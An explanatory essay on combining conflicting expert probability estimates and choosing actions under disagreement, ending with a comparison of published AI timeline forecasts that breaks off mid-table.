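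Theorists often judge a pooling formula by whether its result depends on how the decision-maker arranges the work. One test is whether she can pool each event separately. The panels agreed that the chance of harm is 25% if X holds and 1% if it doesn't, but put the chance of X at 4% and 79%. If she pools their probabilities for X linearly and then works out the chance of harm, she gets 11%, the same as when she pools their estimates of harm directly. With the logarithmic pool, the chance of X is 29%, which makes the chance of harm 7.9%, but pooling the estimates of harm directly gave 6.7%. The logarithmic answer depends on how finely somebody has divided the question. In 1981 Kevin McConway showed that, with three or more possible outcomes, only weighted averages let her pool each event separately, provided that an outcome every expert rules out stays ruled out.

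Another way to judge a pooling method is to check whether it gives the same probability when the panels' estimates are revised for new evidence before pooling as when the pooled estimate is revised afterwards. Suppose the test described earlier, which raises an alarm 80% of the time when harm is coming and 20% of the time when it isn't, now raises one. If each panel revises its own estimate first, Panel A moves to 7.5% and Panel B to 50%, and the linear pool of these is 29%. If she pools first and then revises the 11%, she gets 33%. The logarithmic pool gives 22% in either order.

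The linear pool can also lose independence that everyone accepts. Suppose there are two plants, each panel gives both of them its usual chance of harm, and both panels think that harm at one plant has no bearing on the other. Panel A then puts the chance of harm at both plants at 0.04%, and Panel B puts it at 4%. The linear pool of these is 2.02%, but two independent events with an 11% chance each would both happen only 1.21% of the time. The logarithmic pool keeps the plants independent, with a 6.7% chance of harm at each and 0.44% at both. (It can't preserve every kind of independence in more complicated cases.)

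No formula passes all these tests in general, except by adopting one expert's opinions and ignoring everyone else's.

The linear pool's failures look less serious if the decision-maker thinks that one of the panels is right but doesn't know which. An alarm is then evidence about which panel is right as well as about the harm. Panel B gave an alarm a 32% probability and Panel A gave it 21%, so after an alarm she should give Panel B a weight of about 60% and Panel A about 40%. A linear pool of the panels' revised estimates with those weights gives 33%, the same as pooling first and then revising. Harm at one plant would also suggest that Panel B is right, so she should worry more about the other plant. It is consistent for her to treat the plants as dependent even though each panel regards them as independent.

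### Shared evidence and separate evidence

If both panels said 20%, either pool would give 20%. This is right if the panels have seen the same evidence, but too low if each has separate evidence of danger. Suppose both panels started at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. To reach 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, each must have seen evidence that multiplies the odds by 4.75. If the panels' evidence is entirely separate, the decision-maker should multiply the starting odds by 4.75 twice.

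| How much of each panel's evidence the other also has | Chance of harm when both say 20% |
|---|---|
| All of it | 20% |
| Half of it | 35% |
| None of it | 54% |

("Half" here means that the shared evidence and each panel's private evidence multiply the odds by the same factor, about 2.2.)

This is the multiplicative rule, which needs a starting probability that the panels share and the decision-maker knows. If Panels A and B had both started at 5% and moved to 2% and 20% on separate evidence, the rule would give 8.8%, just above her threshold. Franz Dietrich and Christian List argue that multiplication suits experts with private information and the logarithmic pool suits experts with the same information. They think linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of finding the truth. This seems too harsh when the panels hold rival models and one of them is probably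 right.

A decision-maker seldom knows what evidence each expert has, so forecasters often use a rougher correction called extremizing. They raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%. With a power of 2, for example, a pooled forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 94% (16 to 1). The usual reason is that each expert has only part of the evidence and sensibly stays near 50%, while the group has enough evidence to be more confident.

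In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues tested an extremized geometric mean of odds on forecasts by more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events, and found it more accurate than several widely used formulas. The forecasts came from a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, so the researchers had many settled questions from which to estimate the extremizing power. Someone with two panels and one question has no such record to estimate it from.

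Extremizing can also push the estimate in the wrong direction. If both panels start at 5% and reach 20% on separate evidence, the right answer is 54%, but extremizing the 20% by squaring the odds lowers it to 5.9%. The formula moves any estimate below 50% toward zero, even when both panels have found signs of danger. It is better to move the estimate away from the starting probability. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden have shown that, if each further expert's evidence adds less than the previous expert's, an average moved away from the starting probability by a fixed factor has a better worst-case guarantee than any formula that ignores the starting probability.

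Extremizing is also wrong when the experts share most of their information, because it counts the same evidence repeatedly. If they share a mistaken assumption, their agreement partly results from the mistake, and extremizing pushes the pooled probability closer to 0 or 1 because of it. In the running example, the two panels have already exchanged all their evidence, so extremizing is not justified. A power of 1.5 would lower the linear pool from 11% to about 4%, and she would go without the precaution.

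### Asking experts what the others will say

In a 2017 paper, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a different way to find knowledge that only part of a group has. They asked people for an answer and a prediction of how others would answer, then chose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that got more support than people had predicted.

Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and on average they give "yes" a probability of 65% but expect the average to be 75%. "No" is then surprisingly popular, at 35% against an expected 25%, and it is correct, because the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this expect many others to say Philadelphia, while people who don't know it expect most others to agree with them. Subtracting the expected average from the actual one therefore removes much of what everybody already believed and leaves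 the knowledge of the informed minority. In Prelec and colleagues' tests, choosing the surprisingly popular answer led to about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

Even with only two panels, the decision-maker can ask each to predict the other's estimate. If Panel B predicts Panel A's 2% and can explain it, while Panel A is astonished by Panel B's 20%, Panel B may know everything Panel A knows and something more. She should be careful with this inference, because people with an eccentric false belief also know that others disagree with them and would produce the same pattern. The method works only if most of those who think they have inside knowledge really have it.

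### Cooke's classical model

Equal weights are hard to defend if some experts are much better than others. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which sets the weights by testing the experts. The description of the scoring here follows his *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*.

The analyst first collects about ten seed questions, which are about quantities in the experts' own field whose true values the analyst knows or will know before the study ends. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable because one early study found that experts' performance on them did not predict their performance in their own field.

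For each seed question, the expert gives three figures, which she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These figures divide the possible values into four bands and imply that she gives them probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If she is well calibrated, the true values should fall into the bands in about those proportions.

To measure the mismatch, the analyst calculates

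2N · Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where N is the number of seed questions, pᵢ is the probability of each band and sᵢ is the share of true values that fell into it. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large through bad luck. Here are three imaginary experts with ten seed questions each.

| True values in each band, lowest to highest | Inside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
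|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 2 of 10 | 0.000005 |

An expert could do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also calculates an information score, which measures how concentrated her estimates are compared with a broad background distribution. Doubling this score would require her to roughly halve the width of her ranges. Calibration scores vary far more than information scores, so the information score mainly helps distinguish between experts whose calibration is similar.

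An expert's weight is proportional to the product of her two scores. If the three imaginary experts had information scores of 1, 1.5 and 2.5, they would get 85%, 15% and almost none of the weight. The third would get so little because her ranges, though the narrowest, seldom contain the true value. The experts' distributions are then averaged using these weights, which is called a linear pool.

The analyst also sets a cut-off and gives no weight to any expert whose calibration falls below it. With a cut-off, an expert gets the best long-run score only by stating what she believes. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the pooled forecast the highest score on the seed questions. This often leaves out experts with good scores, because a smaller group already covers what they would add.

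Cooke reports results for 530 experts in 49 studies since 2006, on subjects that include volcanoes, air traffic control and invasive carp. Only 140 of the experts had a calibration score above 0.05, the conventional limit in statistical tests. Within a study, the best and worst scores generally differed by a factor of 10,000 or more. These scores measure how well people state their uncertainty, so an expert with a bad score may still know the subject well. But a decision-maker with a threshold of 8% also needs the stated uncertainty to be right. She can't rely on experts to tell her which of their colleagues are well calibrated, either. In the few studies in which experts rated one another, those with higher ratings tended to have worse calibration scores.

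### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

In Cooke's comparison on the seed questions, performance weights do better than equal weights. This is weak evidence, because he used the same questions to choose the weights. A better test would use questions that played no part in setting the weights, but the quantities of interest are seldom known until long after the study.

In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and tested the pool on the missing question. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would still do at least that well about one time in five. Cooke objected that the procedure is biased against his method, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises her weight in the pool that is then tested on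 that question.

Eggstaff and colleagues then split the seed questions in every possible way, using one part to set the weights and the rest to test them. Ten questions can be split in 1,022 ways. In *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* (Resources, 2016), Cooke uses their results for 62 studies to argue that performance weighting is worthwhile. He also cites his own work with Abigail Colson, which found that performance weighting had an out-of-sample advantage in the professional studies conducted after 2006.

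The later evidence makes it more likely that performance weights are better on average, but nearly all of it comes from people who use the classical model. They mostly judge the pools by calibration multiplied by information, the same measure that sets the weights. Even on the original seed questions, performance weights and equal weights failed the 5% calibration test in roughly the same number of studies. Much of the advantage of performance weights is that they give narrower ranges, which can be valuable because equal weighting of ten experts who disagree may produce a range too wide to use.

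Luck can also affect the weights. In the table above, the expert with most of the weight and the one with little of it differ by only two answers out of ten. Good performance on the seed questions is also useful only if the same skill applies to the real question.

*Structured expert judgment* (Curry, 2015) quotes a volcanologist who used the method to help the British government reconcile the views of a divided group of scientists. He recommends it for many hard-to-assess risks, from earthquakes to lethal doses of a poison. For broader questions, such as the climate in 50 years, he thinks it can only address small parts of the problem and show where knowledge is missing or experts differ. This limit seems sensible. If nobody can write good seed questions, equal weights are easier to defend than weights from a test that only loosely resembles the real question.

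### When nobody knows how far the experts overlap

A decision-maker might know how reliable each panel is but not how often the panels make the same mistakes. In this situation, a family of methods called robust aggregation can be used to find the rule for combining the panels' answers that does best in the worst case, over all the ways those answers could depend on each other.

In the earlier example, the chance of harm is 20% and two panels are each right 70% of the time. One rule is to go without the precaution only when both panels say "safe". This rule costs her 6.52 if their errors are independent and 9.04 if they always give the same answer. It could cost her as much as 10.96 if they miss the harm only together but never raise a false alarm together. If she wants the lowest worst-case cost, she should buy the precaution whatever the panels say.

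This is an instance of a theorem in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021; latest version September 2026). With two possible states of the world and two actions, no rule has a better guarantee than relying only on the best source. In the example, neither panel alone should change her decision, so the best guarantee is the 8 she would have paid anyway.

In the main illustration, a health agency must decide who should get a drug that helps people with Covid (worth 30) and harms people with flu (−20). Patients are equally likely to have either disease. Coughs occur in 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients, and fevers occur in 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients. Nobody has studied how often the two symptoms occur together.

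If the agency treats everyone with a cough, the average result is 8.5 per patient, however the symptoms overlap. If it treats everyone without a fever, the average is 6.5. If it treats everyone who has a cough or has no fever, the average is 8.75 when the symptoms are independent within each disease, but falls to 7.5 when they overlap in the least helpful way.

With more than two actions, the best guarantee can require several sources. Suppose there is also a second drug, for flu, with the payoffs reversed. The agency gets 15 if it uses either symptom alone for both decisions. If it uses the cough to decide on the Covid drug and the fever to decide on the flu drug, it gets 17 however the symptoms are related. De Oliveira and colleagues show that, with two states, a decision-maker never needs more sources than the number of actions minus one. A source that is fairly good at every comparison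 between actions may be useless if, for each comparison, some specialist is better.

They also show that, with two states, some rule with the best guarantee always stays between the most extreme actions that the sources recommend, so if every source recommends the same action, the rule follows them. An extremizer might take a stronger action than any expert recommended, because he assumes that the experts' evidence is at least partly separate. The two approaches differ in that assumption, which a decision-maker can sometimes investigate by asking what data each panel used.

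Arieli, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and Zabarnyi (2025) found that when the sources have the same symmetric reliability, a decision-maker who doesn't know how they are related gets the best worst-case result by following one at random. This holds for both her payoff and her regret, which is how far her payoff falls short of what she could have achieved had she known how the sources were related.

The worst case may be far-fetched, and a decision-maker who prepares for it gives up real information whenever the sources are nearly independent. The theorem also assumes that she understands each source perfectly on its own and sees its raw signal, not just the probability an expert drew from it. Panels with unstated assumptions meet neither condition. The result is still a useful warning that a second panel can do harm if she misjudges how it relates to the first, even when she knows how reliable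 each is.

### Should anyone combine them?

Some analysts think that the search for a better formula is a mistake. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments*, argues that difficulty in combining opinions should be a "warning flag" to look for another kind of analysis. He thinks people too often analyse climate policy as if for a benevolent world dictator who needs one cost-benefit calculation from beginning to end. That calculation requires a single figure at every step, so analysts rely on pooled opinions and leave out important features of the problem, such as how much it varies from place to place.

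Keith also objects that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. If nine of ten invited experts trained in one school of thought, an equal-weight pool gives that school's model 90% of the weight, which partly reflects who was invited.

Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, supports eliciting probabilities from experts but warns against using it as a cheap substitute for research. When experts rely on different models of how something works, he prefers to run the whole analysis separately with each expert's view and see whether the conclusion changes.

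Pooling experts' probabilities too early can understate a risk. For example, a company has ten plants but emergency crews for only three. Panel A thinks each plant has a 2% chance of harm, Panel B thinks 20%, and both regard the plants as independent. If an analyst averages the panels' estimates for each plant to get 11% and treats the plants as independent, the chance of harm at four or more is 1.8%. If the analyst instead calculates that chance under each panel's estimate, it is close to zero for Panel A and 12% for Panel B, which average 6%. The first method leaves out the fact that whichever panel is right about one plant is right about all of them, so it understates the risk by more than two thirds.

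Averaging can also produce a forecast that nobody believes. Suppose one panel expects a river to rise between 1 and 2 metres and another expects between 5 and 6. If the analyst averages the ends of the ranges, he gets 3 to 4 metres, which both panels think very unlikely. A linear pool of the full distributions keeps both possibilities, unless the analyst reports only its mean. Averages of the experts' percentiles failed the 5% calibration test in 18 of 33 studies that used the classical model.

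Clemen and Robert Winkler defended combining experts' probabilities in a 1999 review. They treated a pooled distribution as a summary of the available expert information for the decision-maker, and did not think any one method was best in all circumstances. They also noted that simple averages often do about as well as more complicated formulas. Their position is compatible with much of what Keith and Morgan want, because an analyst can report the individual views alongside a summary.

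Cooke is less conciliatory and treats combining as an engineering problem, in which the analyst builds a pool and tests whether it performs well. An analyst who carries every expert's view through the calculation with equal prominence does not use these tests. If one expert did very well on the seed questions and another did very badly, the person who commissioned the study has to say whether she is willing to ignore that difference. This question is somewhat important because most experts fail the calibration test, but it is less so when experts disagree about a model that no seed question can test, the case that most concerns Keith and Morgan.

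A decision-maker who declines to pool the panels' probabilities still weighs the panels implicitly, unless she uses a decision rule that needs no single probability. If she buys the precaution at a cost of 8 to minimise her expected loss, she is acting as if Panel B deserves more than a third of the weight. She might therefore skip the formula and ask only whether Panel B deserves that much. This is easier to judge than the exact weight, and the answer may be obvious.

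It seems best to first work out which action each panel's view supports, and to pool the views only if those actions differ, because a pooled number adds little when they are the same. The pooling method should then depend on why the panels disagree.

| Kind of disagreement | Method that suits it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The panels answered different questions, or value the harm differently | Do not pool; restate the question, or let the decision-maker judge the values | The average answers no question that anyone asked |
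| Separate evidence, with the same known starting probability | Multiply the evidence, or push the average away from the starting probability | Counting shared evidence twice |
| The same evidence, with different starting probabilities | Logarithmic pool | One estimate near zero acts as a veto |
| Rival models, one of which is probably right | Carry each through, use a linear pool at the end, and revise the weights as evidence arrives | The weights may reflect who was invited |
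| Different ranges for a measurable quantity, with good seed questions available | Cooke's classical model | The seed questions may not resemble the real one |
| A large group in which a minority may know more | The surprisingly popular answer | A confident minority may be wrong |
| Sources whose reliability is known but whose overlap is not | The best single source for each choice between two actions | Wasting evidence if the sources are nearly independent |
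| Unknown | Equal-weight linear and logarithmic pools, side by side | If they recommend different actions, the formula is making the decision |

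## Choosing an action when experts still disagree

When panels still disagree, counting their recommendations is an unsafe way to choose an action, because most experts can reject a conclusion even when each premise behind it has majority support.

### Two to one for each premise, two to one against the conclusion

Suppose a plant needs a precaution only if it has a hidden fault and its backup system would fail to contain the fault. Three experts give their views.

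| | Is there a fault? | Would the backup fail? | Buy the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A panel's majority answers can contradict one another even when each expert is consistent. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found this pattern in courts, where judges vote on linked questions of law and fact, and the philosopher Philip Pettit named the general problem the discursive dilemma. Mongin (2018) notes that it also applies to expert committees. In an example from *Paradoxes*, most of a panel's members agree that carbon emissions exceed some threshold, and most agree that emissions above it would warm the world by two degrees within two decades, but most deny that the warming will happen.

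Changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a theorem by Franz Dietrich and Christian List about yes/no judgments on linked propositions. Suppose a rule works for any consistent set of individual views, keeps every unanimous judgment, always gives a complete and consistent result, and decides each proposition only from the votes on it. For questions linked like these, such a rule can only copy one person's views.

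The usual solution is to have the experts vote on the premises and then derive the conclusion. In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz compare this with a direct vote on the conclusion. Voting on premises is always more likely to give the right answer for the right reasons. It is also usually more likely to give the right answer regardless of the reasons, but a direct vote can do better when the experts are few and not very reliable and the premises are unlikely to hold. The figures below come from their formulas, applied to three experts who are each right about each premise 70% of the time.

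| How often the group is right | Each premise has a 20% chance of being true | Each premise has an 80% chance of being true |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises | 90% | 70% |
| Vote on the conclusion | 93% | 63% |

The direct vote does better in the first column because it gives a "no" more often, and "no" is usually right there. But these percentages give equal weight to a missed danger and a needless precaution. Suppose the harm is certain when both premises are true, and we assign a loss of 100 to the harm and 8 to the precaution. The expected loss in the first column is then 2.4 with a vote on the premises and 2.6 with a direct vote.

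Votes also leave out how sure the experts are. Suppose each "yes" in the first table means 95% and each "no" means 5%, and each expert treats the two premises as independent. Expert 1 then puts the chance of harm at 90%, and the others put it at just under 5%. Two of the three still advise against the precaution, but the average of their estimates is 33%, about four times the level at which the precaution is worth buying.

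### Unanimous advice for opposite reasons

Even unanimous advice can mislead. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5, so fighting is worthwhile only to a man who thinks his chance of winning is above five in six, or about 83%. Both men prefer to fight because each puts his own chance at 85% or more, but they can't both be right. If each man's true chance is 50%, fighting has an expected value of −2 for each.

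Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people agree on a choice but not on the reasons for it. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end the country's traditional way of life, and welcome that. Others value that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge, though the agreement doesn't count against the bridge either.

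Panels that recommend actions can produce the same effect. Suppose Panel A puts the chance of harm at 2% and the loss from it at 350 units, while Panel B puts the chance at 20% and the loss at 35. Both expect to lose 7 without the precaution, so both advise against paying 8 for it. A decision-maker who trusts the panels equally would put the chance at 11%. If she puts the loss at 100, she expects to lose 11 without the precaution, so she should buy it. The decision analyst Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1968 that experts can all prefer one option even when their average probabilities and average values favour another.

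Economists had proved that, except in special cases, a group that must respect every unanimous preference can combine its members' beliefs and values consistently only by letting one member dictate the beliefs or the values. Gilboa and colleagues avoid this result by requiring the group to respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that this weaker requirement is equivalent to averaging the members' probabilities and their values separately, with weights that the theorem does not specify.

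*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a different test, under which a unanimous preference counts only if some single set of beliefs would justify it for everyone. The duel fails this test because no single probability gives both men good odds. But the advice against the precaution passes, because at 2% both panels would still go without it. So the test can rule out bets between people with incompatible beliefs, but it doesn't protect a decision-maker from this kind of bad advice.

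Agreement about probabilities can mislead too. In Mongin's urn example, one ball in ten is white, and two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back. Each then estimates the chance that the number of white balls drawn was even (none or two). For someone who drew a white ball, the number is even only if the other person also drew one, so the chance is 10%. If both say 10%, both must have drawn white balls and the number is certainly even, but a simple average of their answers is still 10%. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses such cases under the name "complementary ignorance". In the urn example, the two people can correct the error by hearing each other's answers and revising their own.

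### Beliefs from the experts, values from the decision-maker

These examples support asking experts how likely the outcomes are and leaving the decision-maker to judge how much the outcomes matter. William Sutherland and Mark Burgman, whose work the University of Cambridge reports, similarly think that experts can help with estimates and predictions, but that an expert who advises on a course of action assumes the decision-maker has the same values and objectives.

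The rule is hard to apply fully. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that before accepting a hypothesis, scientists must decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied that they can report a probability without accepting any hypothesis. But experts also make choices in arriving at a probability. Suppose an expert believes only that a risk lies between 1% and 10%, but must report one number. If she writes 9% because a missed danger seems worse to her than a false alarm, her values have influenced the estimate, and the decision-maker may count them again.

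Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers cannot avoid value judgments in practice. Gregor Betz defends the opposite view, citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that IPCC authors still have to translate their findings into a form that others can use. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* takes the middle position that Jeffrey's approach works when the choice of method adds little uncertainty and nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate the result.

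The middle position seems right, but it is not very reassuring when panels conflict, because their disagreement often comes from their choice of method. The rule is still useful in those cases because it removes the largest and most visible value judgments. A decision-maker can reduce those that remain by accepting a range when an expert has no single number, and by asking which kind of error the expert tried harder to avoid.

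### Rules that need no single probability

A decision-maker who has the panels' probabilities may still have no good reason to weight one panel more heavily than the other. Manski holds that elementary decision theory is enough to make reasonable choices from ranges of predictions. Around 1950, the statisticians Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage developed two rules for choosing without weights.

Under the worst-case rule, she finds each option's highest expected cost across the panels' estimates and chooses the option for which it is lowest. In the running example, the highest expected cost is 8 with the precaution and 20 without it, on Panel B's estimate, so she buys the precaution.

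Under minimax regret, she compares how much worse each option could turn out than the best choice she could have made had she known which panel was right. This difference, her regret, is 6 if she buys and Panel A is right, and 12 if she goes without and Panel B is right, so she buys under this rule too.

She may not have to choose all or nothing. If she has thirty similar sites, for example, she could protect some of them. Suppose that cost and benefit both scale in proportion and that she protects a fraction f. Her regret is 6f if Panel A is right and 12(1 − f) if Panel B is right. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

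6f = 12(1 − f), so f = 2/3

| Option | Expected cost if Panel A is right | Expected cost if Panel B is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the precaution | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Go without it | 2 | 20 | 12 |
| Protect two thirds of the sites | 6 | 12 | 4 |

Partial precaution has the lowest regret, but under the worst-case rule she would still protect every site, since 8 is less than 12. Its low regret also depends heavily on the assumption about scaling, because two thirds of a sea wall may keep out no water. She would then pay 5.3 and keep the whole risk, and her regret could reach 17.3, which is worse than either all-or-nothing choice.

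The two rules can also conflict when she has to choose all or nothing. If the precaution cost 12, she would still buy it under the worst-case rule, because 12 is less than 20. Under minimax regret she would go without it, because her regret could be as high as 10 if she buys now but only 8 if she doesn't. The results differ because only minimax regret takes into account what she wastes if Panel A is right.

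With only two options, minimax regret implicitly gives the panels equal weight. She buys whenever the price is below 11, halfway between the two panels' expected losses, which is the same decision she would reach with an equally weighted linear pool.

Minimax regret is also odd in that an option she rejects can change her choice. Suppose the price is 8 again and someone proposes expanding the plant instead, which would gain 5 units if Panel A is right and lose 30 if Panel B is right. The largest regret is now 13 for buying the precaution, 12 for going without and 22 for expanding. She would switch from buying to going without, even though she rejects the expansion. One could defend the switch on the grounds that she now knows caution could mean missing a gain from expansion. But anyone who can add options to the list still has some influence over the result.

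### Testing where each option fails

Robust decision making, developed at RAND, relies less on a rule for choosing among options. Analysts calculate how each option performs under many combinations of assumptions and look for the conditions that make it fail. They then try to improve the option and test it again. The decision-maker does not have to choose one model at the start.

In the running example, the panels disagreed about X, the premise about a hidden fault, but agreed that the chance of harm is 25% if X is true and 1% if it isn't. An analyst can vary these figures too. The table shows how likely X must be before taking the precaution becomes the better choice.

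| Chance of harm if X holds | 1% chance of harm if X does not hold | 5% chance of harm if X does not hold | 10% chance of harm if X does not hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29% | 15% | Always worse |
| 40% | 18% | 9% | Always worse |

Panel A's 4% for X is below every percentage in the table, and Panel B's 79% is above them all, so the decision-maker doesn't need to settle the chance of harm if X holds, at least within this range. The last column covers the danger raised earlier, that both panels are wrong about the 1% figure and she needs the precaution whether or not X holds.

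The precaution may fail, though the example has so far assumed that it always works. On Panel B's estimate of 20%, it is worth 8 only if it prevents at least 40% of the expected harm. On the pooled estimate of 11%, it has to prevent at least 73%. If nobody has tested the precaution, a trial may be more useful than another discussion of X.

The method cannot show how likely the dangerous conditions are, so the decision-maker still has to judge whether a 10% risk without X is plausible enough to justify paying for X. She also depends on the analyst to choose what to vary. The method's advantage is that she can ask the experts about a few specific conditions instead of asking which panel to believe.

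### Reversible steps, triggers and inquiries

A decision-maker can sometimes limit her loss from being wrong by taking a step she can undo. Suppose the risk is spread evenly over a period, and a free inspection halfway through will show whether X holds. She can buy the precaution for the whole period for 8, with no refund, or rent it for 5 per half. If she trusts the panels equally, her best plan is to rent it for the first half and renew only if X holds, at an expected cost of 7.4. Renting costs more per month, but she can stop paying if Panel A turns out to be right.

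The expected cost of going without protection until the inspection would be about 7.6. People can buy the precaution later, but that will be too late if the harm has already happened, so waiting is less reversible than it may seem.

The panels can also agree in advance on what would change the decision. Suppose they accept that the test described earlier is right 80% of the time and that repeated tests are independent.

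| Test results | Panel A's estimate | Panel B's estimate | Action above an 8% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clear result | 0.5% | 6% | Both go without |
| One alarm | 7.5% | 50% | The panels disagree |
| Two alarms | 25% | 80% | Both buy |

The decision-maker can therefore run one test, go without the precaution if the result is clear, and test again if it is an alarm. Both panels accept two alarms as a trigger for buying the precaution, even though their estimates are still far apart. If an alarm and a clear result cancel out, the panels return to 2% and 20%, and she needs another way to decide. Fixing the trigger beforehand is important because a panel that dislikes the result may otherwise find a reason to discount the test. The trigger must also leave enough time to install the precaution.

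A third possibility is to pay to find out whether X holds. This was worth 4.1 units when she trusted the panels equally, but without weights its value depends on the decision rule. If the inquiry costs 3 and she buys the precaution only when X holds, her total expected cost is 4.3 on Panel A's figures and 9.5 on Panel B's. Under the worst-case rule she would refuse the inquiry, since buying the precaution straight away costs only 8. Under minimax regret she would accept it, because its largest regret is 2.3, compared with 4 for partial precaution. The worst-case rule tends to favor buying protection over learning whether it is needed, and under it she would pay only about 1.5 for the inquiry, compared with about 4.7 under minimax regret.

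### Who gets onto the list of panels

The most common objection to worst-case rules is that they let the most extreme panel decide. Suppose the precaution costs 30, and Panels A and B would both go without it. If a new Panel C puts the chance of harm at 60%, the worst-case rule now tells the decision-maker to buy, because 30 is less than the expected loss of 60. Minimax regret gives the same answer, because the maximum regret is 28 for buying and 30 for not buying. Adding fifty more panels that say 2% would not change the decision under either rule.

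She can check how much weight Panel C would need to justify buying. If Panels A and B share the remaining weight equally, buying is better on average only if Panel C deserves more than 39%. If she thinks it clearly deserves less, she has a reason not to let its advice determine her choice. This requires a rough judgment of probability, and a strict defender of the worst-case rule would say that she has no basis for one. But few people would give an anonymous pamphlet the same influence as a panel that has published its data, so she probably has some basis.

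A related objection is that whoever draws up the list of panels can change the worst case by including or leaving out a single panel. Pooling has the same problem and is in one way easier to manipulate, since five copies of Panel A would pull the average down but leave the worst case and the largest regret unchanged. The decision-maker can limit both kinds of manipulation by setting the conditions for including a panel before she hears any answers. She might require each panel to publish its data, answer written objections and, where seed questions exist, reach a minimum calibration score.

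Entry conditions cannot add a view that no panel holds. Robust decision making helps a little because an analyst can test values outside the range of the panels' estimates. Who was invited then matters less, but someone still has to decide how far outside that range to test.

Under the worst-case rule, a decision-maker may also prefer not to hear free information, because of the dilation problem described earlier. The rule also protects only against dangers that someone has listed. In the running example, suppose Panel D accepts that going without the precaution leads to a loss of at most 20, but thinks the precaution itself has a 15% chance of causing a loss of 100. The worst case for buying becomes 23, so under the same rule she should now go without.

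## Panels on AI capabilities and timelines

Published forecasts of when AI will match human workers differ by decades. Those that groups published or updated in 2026 have median dates ranging from 2028 to 2098. (The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks this is as likely as not to have happened.) Suppose a minister must decide whether to fund a training scheme for office workers that will be worth its cost only if people still do most office work in 2040. She should check whether the forecasts are about the same event before deciding which to believe.

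### Four groups, six questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, who were highly accurate in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026 on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median forecast is a 25% chance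 that they will agree by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after screening. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in such venues.

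Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, has two questions on AGI. The first is about a "weakly general" system, which must pass four tests, including a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The second, stricter question requires a longer conversation test with images and sound, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus listed about 1,800 forecasters for the first question and 1,900 for the second.

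The AI Futures Project is a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. Its main milestone, the Automated Coder, is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the median forecasts of two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

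| Forecast | Who answered | What counts as arrival | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | Invited experts | Most panelists agree that AI beats strong professionals at non-physical work | It happens before 2100 | 2050 (superforecasters 2047) |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Published AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues undisrupted | 2042 |
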